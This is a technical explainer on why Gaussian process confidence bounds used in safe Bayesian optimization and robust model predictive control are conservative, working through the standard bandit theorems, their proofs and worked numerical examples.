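# Why Gaussian process confidence bounds are conservative in safe control and exploration, and what they assume

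## What is a Gaussian process confidence bound, and what is it for?

A Gaussian process confidence bound is an interval around a predicted value, wide enough that the true value of an unknown function lies inside it with high probability. Gaussian process (GP) regression, a statistical method for learning a function from noisy data, gives a prediction at every input and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data. The bound is the prediction plus or minus a multiple of that standard deviation. Engineers use it in safe control and safe exploration, where a machine has to improve by trying different inputs, some of which would damage it. The machine tries only inputs for which the whole interval lies within the safe range.

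The running example is a machine whose controller has a single adjustable gain x. Its performance at that gain is f(x), which must never fall below a threshold h. The function f is unknown, and the only way to learn about it is to run the machine at some gain x_t and record y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t, where ε_t is noise. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that such runs take time and wear out the equipment, so the engineer wants few of them. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a controller this way on a real four-rotor aircraft, starting from a safe but poor setting. They used the threshold as a proxy for stability, because an unstable controller performs poorly over a long enough flight.

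### Predicting performance from a few trials

A GP is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Two things fix it: a mean function, which most authors set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

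where ℓ is the length scale. Under this kernel, performances at two gains one length scale apart have correlation 0.61. At two length scales the correlation is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01, so a trial carries almost no information that far away.

The Matérn kernels are the main alternative. They have an extra parameter for smoothness. The roughest in common use is exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), and the next roughest is (1 + √3|x − x′|/ℓ) exp(−√3|x − x′|/ℓ). Functions drawn from a GP with the squared exponential kernel have derivatives of every order, while Matérn draws have only finite smoothness (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). An engineer who chooses a kernel is therefore making an assumption about how abruptly performance can change with the gain.

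After t trials, the posterior mean and variance at any gain x are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

y_t now stands for the column of all t results, k_t(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each gain already tried, K_t is the matrix of kernel values among those gains, and λ is the noise variance that the engineer enters. Because the results appear only in the mean, σ_t for a fixed kernel depends on which gains were tried and not on the results, so a surprising result does not widen it.

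Take a single trial at x = 0 with result y = 2, a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, and λ = 0.01. The matrix inverse becomes division by 1.01, and the formulas give:

| Gain x | μ_1(x) | σ_1(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

Two length scales away from the tested input, the prediction has fallen most of the way back to the prior mean of zero, and the standard deviation is nearly as large as it was before the trial.

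### The function space behind the kernel

The same kernel also generates a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The construction starts from finite weighted sums of kernel functions, f = a_1 k(·, x_1) + … + a_n k(·, x_n), in which each term is a bump centred at one point. The squared norm of such a sum is

‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

The full space also contains the limits of sequences of these sums that converge in the norm. The posterior mean μ_t is one of these sums, with one bump at each gain tried.

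A sum of two kernel functions shows what the norm measures. With ℓ = 1, k(0, 1) = 0.607. The function f₊ = k(·, 0) + k(·, 1) has squared norm 1 + 1 + 2(0.607) = 3.21, so its norm is 1.79, and its value is 1.61 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The function f₋ = k(·, 0) − k(·, 1) has squared norm 1 + 1 − 2(0.607) = 0.79, so its norm is only 0.89, but its values are also much smaller, 0.39 at x = 0 and −0.39 at x = 1. When both are scaled to equal 1 at x = 0, f₊ has norm 1.12 and equals 1 again at x = 1, while f₋ has norm 2.25 and falls to −1. A function that changes quickly over a length scale therefore has a larger norm than a slowly changing function of similar height. This is why *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) calls the norm a measure of a function's complexity and treats a limit on it as a smoothness requirement.

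The norm also limits how large a function's values can be. Every function in the space satisfies |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x), and the kernels above have k(x, x) = 1, so a function with norm at most B stays between −B and B. The norm is also connected to the GP's standard deviation, as Kanagawa and colleagues discuss at length. If the data had no noise, σ_t(x) would equal the largest error that μ_t(x) could make on any function of norm 1, and the error on a function of norm B would be at most Bσ_t(x). A standard deviation from a probability model can therefore be used in a guarantee about a function that is not random.

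### Is the function random, or only the noise?

"With high probability" can mean two different things here. In the Bayesian reading, f is random, drawn from the GP prior. If the noise is normal with variance λ, then given the data, f(x) is normal with mean μ_t(x) and standard deviation σ_t(x), so μ_t(x) ± 2σ_t(x) contains f(x) with probability of about 95%. This requires no limit on any norm of f. In the frequentist reading, f is fixed and only the noise is random. A 95% interval must then contain f(x) in at least 95% of repetitions of the experiment on the same f, and this must hold for every f that the assumptions allow.

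Suppose that the true performance has a dip between two gains that the engineer has tried, and that the dip is much narrower than the length scale. The prior gives such functions very little weight, so the Bayesian 95% can be correct as an average over draws from the prior even though, for this machine, the interval over the dip will miss in nearly every repetition. Repeating the experiment doesn't help because fresh noise at the same two gains gives no information about what lies between them. A frequentist bound instead assumes that f lies in the RKHS with ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known B. A deep, narrow dip has a large norm, so either B is large enough to allow for it, which makes the interval wide, or the assumption rules it out.

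The two readings concern different functions. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels on an interval of gains, a draw from the GP lies outside the RKHS with probability one. Someone who took the prior literally would therefore have to regard the frequentist assumption as false. However, Kanagawa and colleagues show that under suitable conditions the draws lie in a slightly larger RKHS that includes slightly rougher functions.

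Robust control usually calls for the frequentist kind of bound, as Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) explain in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*. A robust method takes a set of possible systems and finds one controller that works for all of them. If the set contains the true system with probability at least 1 − δ, the controller works with at least that probability. The guarantee has to hold for the particular machine being controlled, whereas a Bayesian bound holds on average over systems drawn from the prior.

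The preference for frequentist bounds is not universal. Much of the predictive-control work reviewed in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bayesian interpretation and requires constraints to hold with a chosen probability under the GP's own distribution, partly because worst-case designs can be so cautious. The choice also depends on how bad a failure would be. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard safety requirements, where one violation may wreck the plant or hurt a patient, from problems in which a robot can fall over a few times and keep learning. The frequentist guarantee is most useful when safety requirements are hard.

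### Every input, every round

Even a correct frequentist interval at one gain would not be enough. What the algorithms below require is a uniform bound:

P( |f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all x and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the noise, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The scaling factor β_t depends, in the standard theorems, on B, the noise level, δ, and either the data or a worst case over possible data.

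Because the words "for all" sit inside the probability, the bound must hold at every gain and in every round at once, with the stated probability. If an engineer instead relied on a separate 95% interval in each of 50 rounds, and their failures were independent, the chance that all 50 held would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real intervals share data, so the true figure would differ, but separate guarantees are not enough when a single failure can cause a crash. They also don't account for how the algorithm chooses gains. It computes an interval at every candidate gain and picks one whose lower end looks good, which favours gains whose performance the model has overestimated. The choice also depends on earlier noise, because earlier results shaped the model. A bound that holds at every gain and in every round remains valid however the algorithm chooses.

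### Certifying inputs: SafeOpt

The best-known use of the bound in safe exploration is SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses a probabilistic model to search for a function's maximum. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendations and on data from spinal cord stimulation in rats, where a bad electrode setting can be painful.

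SafeOpt begins with a seed set of inputs that the user knows to be safe. In each round it computes the interval μ_{t−1}(x) ± β_t σ_{t−1}(x) and intersects it with the earlier intervals for the same x, which gives an interval with lower end ℓ_t(x) and upper end u_t(x). Because the bound holds in all rounds at once, f(x) lies in every interval and so in their intersection. Intersecting the intervals also ensures that the lower end never decreases.

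The original rule for certifying a new input x′ also assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change. The rule adds x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance. Sui and colleagues also give a more direct variant, which certifies x′ when its own lower bound meets the threshold, ℓ_t(x′) ≥ h. Berkenkamp and colleagues used only the direct rule on their quadrotor, because in practice L was one more number to tune.

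Among the certified inputs, the algorithm considers those that might be the maximum, because their upper bound reaches the best lower bound found so far, and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. It tries the one with the widest interval. If the bound holds, every input that the direct rule certifies is safe, because f(x) ≥ ℓ_t(x) ≥ h there. The bound fails with probability at most δ. The theorem for the original rule also guarantees that, after enough rounds, SafeOpt comes within a chosen ε of the best value it could have reached from the seed by safe steps. This guarantee doesn't extend to the global maximum, which may lie beyond a stretch of unsafe gains.

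For the single trial in the table, with performance measured so that h = 0, the direct rule certifies gains from −0.82 to 0.82 when β = 2, from −0.46 to 0.46 when β = 4, and from −0.17 to 0.17 when β = 10. The data and the prediction are the same each time. A larger multiplier leaves a narrower range of gains for the next trial, so a search that can only expand gradually needs many more trials to make progress.

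### Planning for every function inside the bound

In the second main use, the unknown function describes how the machine moves. The next state is the output of a known model plus an unknown error g, which depends on the current state and the control input. A GP learns g from recorded motion. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first, and then plans again from the new state. Robust MPC with a learned model requires the plan to satisfy the constraints for every g inside the GP bound.

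Scampicchio and colleagues explain how a confidence bound gives a probabilistic safety guarantee. Let Δ be the event that the true function g lies inside the bound everywhere, which has probability at least 1 − δ. If the controller keeps the system safe for every function inside the bound, then the system is safe whenever Δ occurs, and so is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Because Δ accounts for all the randomness of learning, designing the controller becomes an ordinary worst-case problem.

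That problem is still hard because errors accumulate along the plan. After one step, the state is known only to lie within some region, and the next prediction has to start from every point in that region. The model's errors at different steps are not independent, because the same fixed g acts at every step. Koller and colleagues therefore avoid assuming independence. At each step, they enclose all possible next states in an ellipsoid whose size accounts for β_t σ_t, the known model's curvature, and how fast g can vary. They also require that every plan can end in a region where a backup controller is known to keep the system safe.

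*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier schemes that enclose sets inside larger sets often produce regions that grow exponentially along the horizon, even for stable linear systems. Its own method surrounds the predicted path with a tube whose size at each moment is given by a single number. The GP bound increases that number, and the stabilising effect of feedback reduces it. The planner then tightens every constraint in proportion to the tube's size, so if a drone must stay above some height, the planner keeps its predicted path higher by a margin. This method also assumes that the unknown function lies in a known RKHS with a known norm bound. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption separately for each component of the dynamics.

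The multiplier β_t thus affects the plan at every step of the horizon, so a wide bound does more harm here than in a one-off choice of gain. Control performance usually gets worse as the uncertainty set grows, and if the set is too large, there may be no controller that achieves the goal for every possibility in it.

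## What do the standard bounds say, and how are they proved?

The scaling factors that engineers cite come mostly from theorems about bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's payoff. The learner uses earlier noisy payoffs to pick each option, much as SafeOpt picks gains, so the theorems already allow for adaptive sampling. The three theorems that matter here all assume that f is a fixed function in the RKHS of a known kernel, with ‖f‖ ≤ B, and bound the error by β_t σ_t(x) at every input and in every round. They differ in their assumptions about the noise and their formulas for β_t.

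### Three theorems in one notation

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved the earliest of the three bounds in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, and the original SafeOpt relied on it. Their Theorem 6 assumes that each noise term has mean zero given everything before it, and that no noise term exceeds a known R in size. Normally distributed noise violates the second condition because it is unbounded.

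Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, weakened the condition on size to a condition on tails. Their Theorem 2 assumes conditionally R-sub-Gaussian noise, which means that for every number a,

E[exp(aε_t) | the past and x_t] ≤ exp(a²R²/2).

Zero-mean noise satisfies this condition if it is normal with standard deviation at most R, or if it is confined to an interval of length 2R. The noise may vary with the gains and over time, but its mean must stay at zero whatever has happened so far. If a battery runs down during the session and makes later results systematically low, none of the three theorems applies.

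*Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, 2012), a doctoral thesis that later papers usually cite as 2013, makes the same noise assumption and gives a formula that uses the actual data. Theorem 3.11 states the result for linear functions on a Hilbert space, and a remark translates it to kernels.

| Theorem | Noise | λ | β_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | zero mean, size at most R | R² | √(2B² + 300 γ_{t+1} ln³((t+1)/δ)) |
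| Chowdhury and Gopalan | R-sub-Gaussian | 1 + 2/T | B + R√(2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ))) |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | R-sub-Gaussian | any fixed λ > 0 | B + (R/√λ)√(log det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)) |

Here T is the total number of rounds, which the user has to fix in advance, and all logarithms are natural. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets λ slightly above 1 however noisy the machine is. In their synthetic experiments, they instead set λ = R², with R² at 1% of the function's range, a choice the theorem as stated doesn't cover.

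### Splitting the error in two

The derivation of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound starts by rewriting GP regression as a linear problem. Let φ(x) be the function k(·, x), the bump centred at x. In an RKHS, f(x) is the inner product ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, so it is linear in φ(x) even if it is a complicated function of the gain x. The posterior mean is therefore an ordinary regularised least-squares estimate with φ(x) as its feature vector, which has infinitely many dimensions for the squared exponential kernel.

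Write φ(x)ᵀg for the inner product of φ(x) with a function g, and let

A_t = λI + Σ_s φ(x_s)φ(x_s)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the t trials so far. A_t is large in the directions of function space that the trials have covered, and equals λ in the directions that they have not touched. The formulas for the mean and variance become

μ_t(x) = φ(x)ᵀ A_t⁻¹ Σ_s φ(x_s) y_s

σ_t²(x) = λ φ(x)ᵀ A_t⁻¹ φ(x).

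Now substitute y_s = f(x_s) + ε_s. The part of the sum that involves f equals (A_t − λI)f, so

μ_t(x) − f(x) = −λ φ(x)ᵀ A_t⁻¹ f + φ(x)ᵀ A_t⁻¹ S_t, with S_t = Σ_s ε_s φ(x_s).

The first term is the error from measuring f at only a few gains and from λ pulling the estimate towards zero. It would remain even if every measurement were exact. An inner product is at most the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so this term is at most ‖f‖ · λ‖A_t⁻¹φ(x)‖. Since no eigenvalue of A_t is smaller than λ, λ‖A_t⁻¹φ(x)‖ is at most σ_t(x). The first term is therefore at most Bσ_t(x), and the argument so far has not used probability.

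For the noise term, split A_t⁻¹ into two square roots and apply Cauchy–Schwarz again:

|φ(x)ᵀ A_t⁻¹ S_t| ≤ ‖A_t^(−1/2) φ(x)‖ · ‖A_t^(−1/2) S_t‖ = (σ_t(x)/√λ) · N_t,

where N_t = ‖A_t^(−1/2) S_t‖. The gain x appears in σ_t(x) but not in N_t. A limit on that one number therefore bounds the noise error at every gain at once, even when there are infinitely many of them, and the proof never has to go through the candidates one by one. N_t is also a finite calculation despite the infinite-dimensional notation, because N_t² = εᵀK_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ε, where ε is the column of all t noise terms.

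### The self-normalised inequality

The remaining step is to bound N_t, which is difficult because sampling is adaptive. If the engineer had fixed all the gains beforehand, S_t would be a sum of independent terms, and standard results would apply. In SafeOpt, each gain after the first depends on the earlier noise terms, so the terms ε_s φ(x_s) are dependent in a way that nobody can write down in advance.

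The algorithm picks x_s before the machine produces ε_s, so the next term of S_t still has mean zero given the past, whatever rule the algorithm uses. This makes S_t a martingale. Probabilists call N_t self-normalised because it measures S_t relative to A_t, which is built from the same sequence of gains. Abbasi-Yadkori mentions a familiar related quantity, Student's t-statistic, which is a sum divided by an estimate of its own spread.

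The inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

N_t² ≤ R² [log det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)].

The proof is easiest to follow as a story about betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and chooses a function g before the first trial. In each round, after seeing x_s but before seeing ε_s, the gambler places a bet that multiplies the money by

exp(g(x_s)ε_s/R − g(x_s)²/2).

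The gambler tends to win when the noise has the same sign as g(x_s). Setting a = g(x_s)/R in the sub-Gaussian condition shows that the factor multiplying the gambler's wealth is at most 1 on average, however the algorithm chose x_s. The wealth is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, meaning that its expected value never rises.

A gambler who happened to choose a g that matches the noise would become very rich, but the best g is known only afterwards. So the gambler spreads the initial stake over many functions, in proportion to how likely each is under a GP with mean zero and covariance k/λ. A mixture of games that don't favour the gambler doesn't favour the gambler either. Because everything in the average is Gaussian, the total wealth has a closed form:

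W_t = det(I + K_t/λ)^(−1/2) · exp(N_t²/(2R²)).

Abbasi-Yadkori traces this technique, the method of mixtures, to Robbins and Siegmund in 1970. The exponential grows when the noise correlates with any function, and the determinant accounts for the loss from averaging over functions without knowing in advance which one to use.

The last step uses Ville's inequality: a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If the probability were higher, the gambler could stop when the wealth first reached 1/δ and leave with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in this game. So with probability at least 1 − δ, W_t stays below 1/δ in every round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the inequality being proved. It holds for all t at once because Ville's inequality covers every round, so δ doesn't have to be divided among the rounds.

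In finitely many dimensions the gambler can draw g as a Gaussian vector with covariance I/λ, but no such distribution exists on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. The three published proofs handle this problem differently. Abbasi-Yadkori replaces λI with a sequence of operators for which the distribution does exist, and takes a limit. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, restrict the space to its first N basis functions, apply the finite-dimensional result, and let N grow. Chowdhury and Gopalan draw g from the GP as a random function and add an independent random number of variance η to each of its values, because K_t has no inverse when the algorithm tries the same input twice. They set λ = 1 + η and choose η = 2/T, which is why their theorem has λ = 1 + 2/T.

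### Putting the pieces together

Adding the two parts of the error gives |μ_t(x) − f(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all x and all t, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

β_t = B + (R/√λ) · √(log det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)).

In the earlier example, the machine has had a single trial at x = 0, with k(0, 0) = 1 and λ = 0.01. Suppose the noise has R = 0.1, so that R/√λ = 1, and the engineer assumes B = 2 and wants δ = 0.05. The determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, its logarithm is 4.62, and 2 log(1/δ) is 5.99. The last two sum to 10.61, so the noise part of the multiplier is √10.61 = 3.26. Adding B gives β_1 = 5.26.

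Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 paper on safe Bayesian optimization misprints this formula with 2 ln((1/δ) det(I + K_t/λ)) under the root. The determinant should be raised to the power one half, as it is in the thesis and in the 2024 paper's next display. The misprinted bound still holds because the determinant is never below 1, but it counts log det twice and gives a noise part of 3.90 instead of 3.26.

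The other slip can make the interval too narrow when λ is below 1. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues printed a closely related theorem with R in front of the root instead of R/√λ and, for λ below 1, with K_t instead of K_t/λ inside the determinant. Their 2024 restatement changes both. One example is a function that is zero everywhere, with one trial at x = 0, B = 1, normal noise with standard deviation R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The 2021 multiplier is then 1.26, and the interval at x = 0 misses the true value in about 21% of repetitions instead of at most 5%. The 2024 multiplier is 4.26.

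### What each ingredient does

B accounts for everything the trials did not reveal about f. It is an added term in the multiplier, so doubling B raises the multiplier by B's original value, and more data does not reduce B.

R accounts for the noise, and it has to be large enough to cover the noisiest gain and the noisiest moment, even if the machine is much quieter elsewhere. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) tries to loosen this requirement. It drops the mixture argument and proves an inequality that depends on a running upper bound on the noise variance.

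The width of the interval depends only weakly on the failure probability δ. In the example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises 2 log(1/δ) from 5.99 to 13.82 and β_1 from 5.26 to 6.29. This makes the chance of failure fifty times smaller and the interval about a fifth wider.

The proof doesn't require λ to equal the true noise variance, so the engineer can choose any positive value that doesn't depend on the data. A larger λ lowers β_t by shrinking both R/√λ and the determinant, but it also raises σ_t(x), because the model then gives each measurement less weight. Fiedler and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best choice is unclear. Whitehouse and colleagues later showed that matching λ to the smoothness of the kernel allows stronger guarantees for long runs.

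### Why the determinant measures learning

Srinivas and colleagues give an identity that makes the determinant much easier to read:

log det(I + K_t/λ) = Σ_s log(1 + σ_{s−1}²(x_s)/λ).

Each trial adds a term that compares how uncertain the model was about that gain just before the trial with how noisy the measurement is. A trial at a gain the model already knows well adds little. If the machine in the example runs a second time, the total depends on where:

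| Second gain | log det(I + K_2/λ) | β_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a repeat) | 5.30 | 5.36 |
| 0.1 | 5.71 | 5.42 |
| 1 | 8.78 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.90 |

If f were a draw from the GP and the noise were normal with variance λ, half of the log determinant would equal the mutual information between the function and the measurements, which is the amount by which the measurements reduce the uncertainty about f. The frequentist theorem makes neither assumption, so there the determinant is only a number that the engineer calculates from the kernel, λ and the list of gains tried. Like σ_t, it doesn't use the measured results.

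Learning more raises the multiplier because of S_t. In a direction of function space that no trial has covered, the prediction stays at its prior value and noise cannot move it. Once a trial covers that direction, the estimate responds to the data there, including the noise. Each newly covered direction therefore adds another way for noise to cause error in the estimate, and N_t has to account for all of them together.

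The growth of β_t hardly matters near the data, because σ_t falls much faster than β_t rises. Before any trial, the formula gives β_0 = 4.45 and an interval of ±4.45 everywhere. After one trial at x = 0, the interval there is ±0.52. At x = 3, however, σ_1 is still practically 1, so the interval widens to ±5.26 even though the trial gave no information about that gain. SafeOpt prevents this widening by intersecting each interval with the earlier ones.

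### Replacing the determinant by its maximum

The information gain γ_t is the largest value that half the log determinant can take over all choices of t inputs. Putting it in place of the actual value gives a bound that is never smaller:

β_t ≤ B + (R/√λ)√(2(γ_t + log(1/δ))).

Chowdhury and Gopalan take this step at the end of their proof. The extra "+1" in their bound comes from η, which adds t log(1 + 2/T), at most 2, to the log determinant.

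Replacing the determinant with γ_t makes it possible to prove in advance how quickly an algorithm will find a good gain, because γ_t is known before the first trial and the determinant only after the trials. A safety check during operation does not need a value in advance. Fiedler and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a robust controller needs an uncertainty set only once the data are in, so it can use the actual determinant.

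γ_t is larger and also hard to compute, because finding the best set of t inputs is NP-hard, as Srinivas and colleagues note. They instead bound it using a greedy rule that picks the input with the largest σ each time, which requires no measurements. This rule reaches at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the maximum, so γ_t is at most about 1.58 times the value the rule achieves. Published growth rates for common kernels (discussed later) are an alternative, but they leave out constants, so they don't give the actual number needed for a controller.

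### Where the 300 comes from

The constants in the 2009 theorem look arbitrary beside those in the other two because they come from a different proof. Srinivas and colleagues track the squared error of μ_t in a norm that combines the RKHS norm with the errors at the inputs already tried. In each round, this quantity changes by a mean-zero random step plus an amount controlled by γ_t. They bound the sum of the random steps with Freedman's inequality (1975), which requires a cap on each step and on the total variance. The theorem assumes bounded noise in order to cap each step.

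Two features of the proof widen the interval. The possible size of each step depends on the current error, so the proof must use induction, assuming that the bound has held so far. The proof also applies the inequality to one round at a time, so it assigns round T a failure probability of δ/T² and adds these up. After T trials, the squared multiplier must therefore be at least 144γ_T log(T²/δ) and at least the square of (8/3) log(T²/δ). The expression 300γ ln³ is a convenient way to satisfy both conditions. Chowdhury and Gopalan estimate that their theorem narrows the interval by a factor of roughly ln^(3/2) t.

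Abbasi-Yadkori also objects that the 2009 proof works only for Gaussian noise, because one of its lemmas uses the formula for the Gaussian density. This seems to be a misreading. The lemma uses the density only to split a quadratic expression into a sum over rounds, and the resulting identity holds for any numbers, whatever distribution produced them.

### A bound that few people used

The thesis has the smallest multiplier of the three results for a given λ, and the only one that an engineer can compute directly from the data. Yet hardly anyone used it for years. Chowdhury and Gopalan's paper and *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* both extended an earlier finite-dimensional inequality by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári to an RKHS in 2017, although the thesis had already done so.

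Control researchers also missed it, even though the thesis is about control problems and has "control" in its title. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues still knew of no attempt in control to use a GP bound based on the actual data. They derived their own version by following Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof but omitting the step that introduces γ_t. They did cite the thesis as conceptually similar work from the bandit literature, and in 2024 they wrote out the kernel formula that follows from it.

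Whitehouse and colleagues found that bandit researchers had also neglected the result, and that some had since independently proved strictly weaker versions. They credit the exact corollary in the thesis and present their own contribution as a simpler proof, so the 2024 paper is not quite fair in saying they rediscovered the result.

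## Why are the bounds wider than the errors they cover?

Fiedler and colleagues warned in 2024 that the two older bounds can stop exploration completely, even for an engineer who knows B and the noise level. The thesis's bound is narrower, but its intervals are still much wider than the errors that usually occur. Only part of this extra width is needed for a safety guarantee, and the rest serves no purpose. An example small enough to work by hand separates the two parts.

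### One gain, ten runs

The engineer runs the machine ten times at the gain x = 0. The kernel is squared exponential with ℓ = 1, so k(0, 0) = 1. The noise is normal with standard deviation R = 0.1. The engineer enters λ = 0.01, assumes B = 2 and wants δ = 0.01.

Every entry of K_10 is 1, so the matrix inverse again reduces to division, by 10 + λ = 10.01. The prediction μ_10(0) is the average result times 10/10.01. The variance is σ² = 0.01/10.01, so σ = 0.0316. The log determinant is log(1001) = 6.91, and 2 log(1/δ) is 9.21. The noise part of the multiplier is therefore √16.12 = 4.01, β is 6.01, and the half-width of the interval is 0.190.

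The actual error here has two parts. The factor 10/10.01 shrinks the prediction towards zero by a thousandth of f(0), which is at most 0.002 because |f(0)| ≤ 2. The average of the ten noise terms has standard deviation 0.0316 and stays within 0.081 of zero 99% of the time. Together, these mean that a half-width of 0.083 is enough for a 99% interval at this one gain after the tenth run. The theorem's interval is more than twice as wide.

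The table goes from the narrow interval to the wide ones in steps. It uses σ̃, the part of σ that does not come from noise, which the next subsection derives.

| Interval at x = 0 | Half-width | What the increase buys |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, this gain only, after run ten only | 0.083 | |
| Any R-sub-Gaussian noise | 0.105 | The noise need not be normal |
| Every gain, every round, any rule for choosing gains | 0.129 | Uniformity and adaptive sampling |
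| Bσ in place of Bσ̃ (the thesis's bound) | 0.190 | Nothing |
| γ_10 in place of the determinant | 0.298 | A width that the engineer can compute before the first run |
| The 2009 constants of Srinivas and colleagues | at least 19 | Nothing |

The second row uses a formula for a single input from *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026). The formula multiplies the noise in the prediction by √(2 log(2/δ)) = 3.26, but 2.58 is enough if the noise is normally distributed.

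### One standard deviation for two kinds of error

The prediction is a weighted sum of the results, μ_t(x) = Σ_i h_i(x) y_i, with weights h(x) = (K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x). The two parts of the error from the earlier proof are then f(x) − Σ_i h_i(x) f(x_i) and the noise summed with the same weights.

Teutsch and colleagues calculate the first part without the approximation in the older proofs. Since f(x) is the inner product of f with k(·, x), the first part is the inner product of f with the function

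r = k(·, x) − Σ_i h_i(x) k(·, x_i),

and so it is at most B‖r‖. Expanding the squared norm gives

‖r‖² = k(x, x) − 2h(x)ᵀk_t(x) + h(x)ᵀK_t h(x).

By the definition of the weights, K_t h(x) = k_t(x) − λh(x). Substituting this into the last term leaves

σ̃_t²(x) = ‖r‖² = σ_t²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖².

The GP's variance is thus the sum of σ̃², which measures how much the choice of gains has left unexplored, and λ‖h‖², which is the variance in the prediction caused by noise of variance λ. The thesis's bound applies both B and the noise factor to the whole of σ, so B also multiplies the contribution from noise, and the noise factor also multiplies the contribution from the unexplored part.

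At x = 0, each of the ten weights is 1/10.01, so λ‖h‖² = 0.000998 and σ² = 0.000999. Almost all of the variance is noise. The rest gives σ̃ = 0.001, so the worst possible error from the unexplored part is Bσ̃ = 0.002, while the bound allows Bσ = 0.063. The bound is this wide because one step in the proof described earlier used the fact that no eigenvalue of A_t is smaller than λ. Here λ is 0.01, but ten runs have raised the eigenvalue in the direction relevant to x = 0 to 10.01.

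Away from the data, the bound's allowance for noise grows with σ, even though the error caused by noise shrinks. All ten runs were at the gain x = 0, so the noise error at any other gain x is the error at x = 0 multiplied by k(x, 0), which decreases with distance.

| Gain x | Unexplored part: allowed | Unexplored part: worst case | Noise: allowed | Noise: enough for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
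| 0 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 1.591 | 1.590 | 3.193 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 4.015 | 0.001 |

At a point three length scales from the data, the confidence bound is ±6.01 around a prediction of almost zero, even though the norm bound alone implies that f lies between −2 and 2.

This matters for exploration because new gains are always some distance from those already tested. Suppose the ten results average 1.5 and the safety threshold is h = 0. SafeOpt's direct rule then certifies gains from −0.24 to 0.24 under the thesis's bound. With the two smaller allowances in the table's third and fifth columns, the rule would certify gains from −0.62 to 0.62, with the same failure probability and assumptions. Published theorems, discussed later, recover some of this loss.

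### The worst function in the ball

Once σ̃ replaces σ, the allowance for the unexplored part cannot shrink without more information, because for any gain x, the function B·r/‖r‖ has norm exactly B and its error at x is exactly Bσ̃. For x = 0, this function is close to 2k(·, 0). At the tested gain, 2k(·, 0) equals 2, and the prediction would be 1.998 without noise.

The worst function for x = 1 is almost zero at the tested gain, x = 0, and rises to 1.59 at x = 1, one length scale away. Its negative falls to −1.59 there. One of these two functions is dangerous, but even ten thousand runs at x = 0 could hardly distinguish them, so the interval at x = 1 has to contain both values.

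Most functions in the ball are much easier to predict. If the true function were 1.5k(·, 0), the noise-free prediction would be right to within a thousandth at every gain, but the interval at x = 1 would still be ±4.78. That is much wider than such functions need, but the data can't show whether the true function is one of them. The width that comes from the norm ball is needed to guarantee that the bound holds for every function in it. A smaller B would reduce that width, if the engineer could justify one.

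### Every gain, every round, every rule for choosing

The increase from 0.105 to 0.129 in the first table looks small, partly because the example is a favorable case for the theorem. All the runs are at one gain, so a limit on a single number, the average noise, limits the noise error everywhere, and the bound doesn't have to be any wider to cover every gain.

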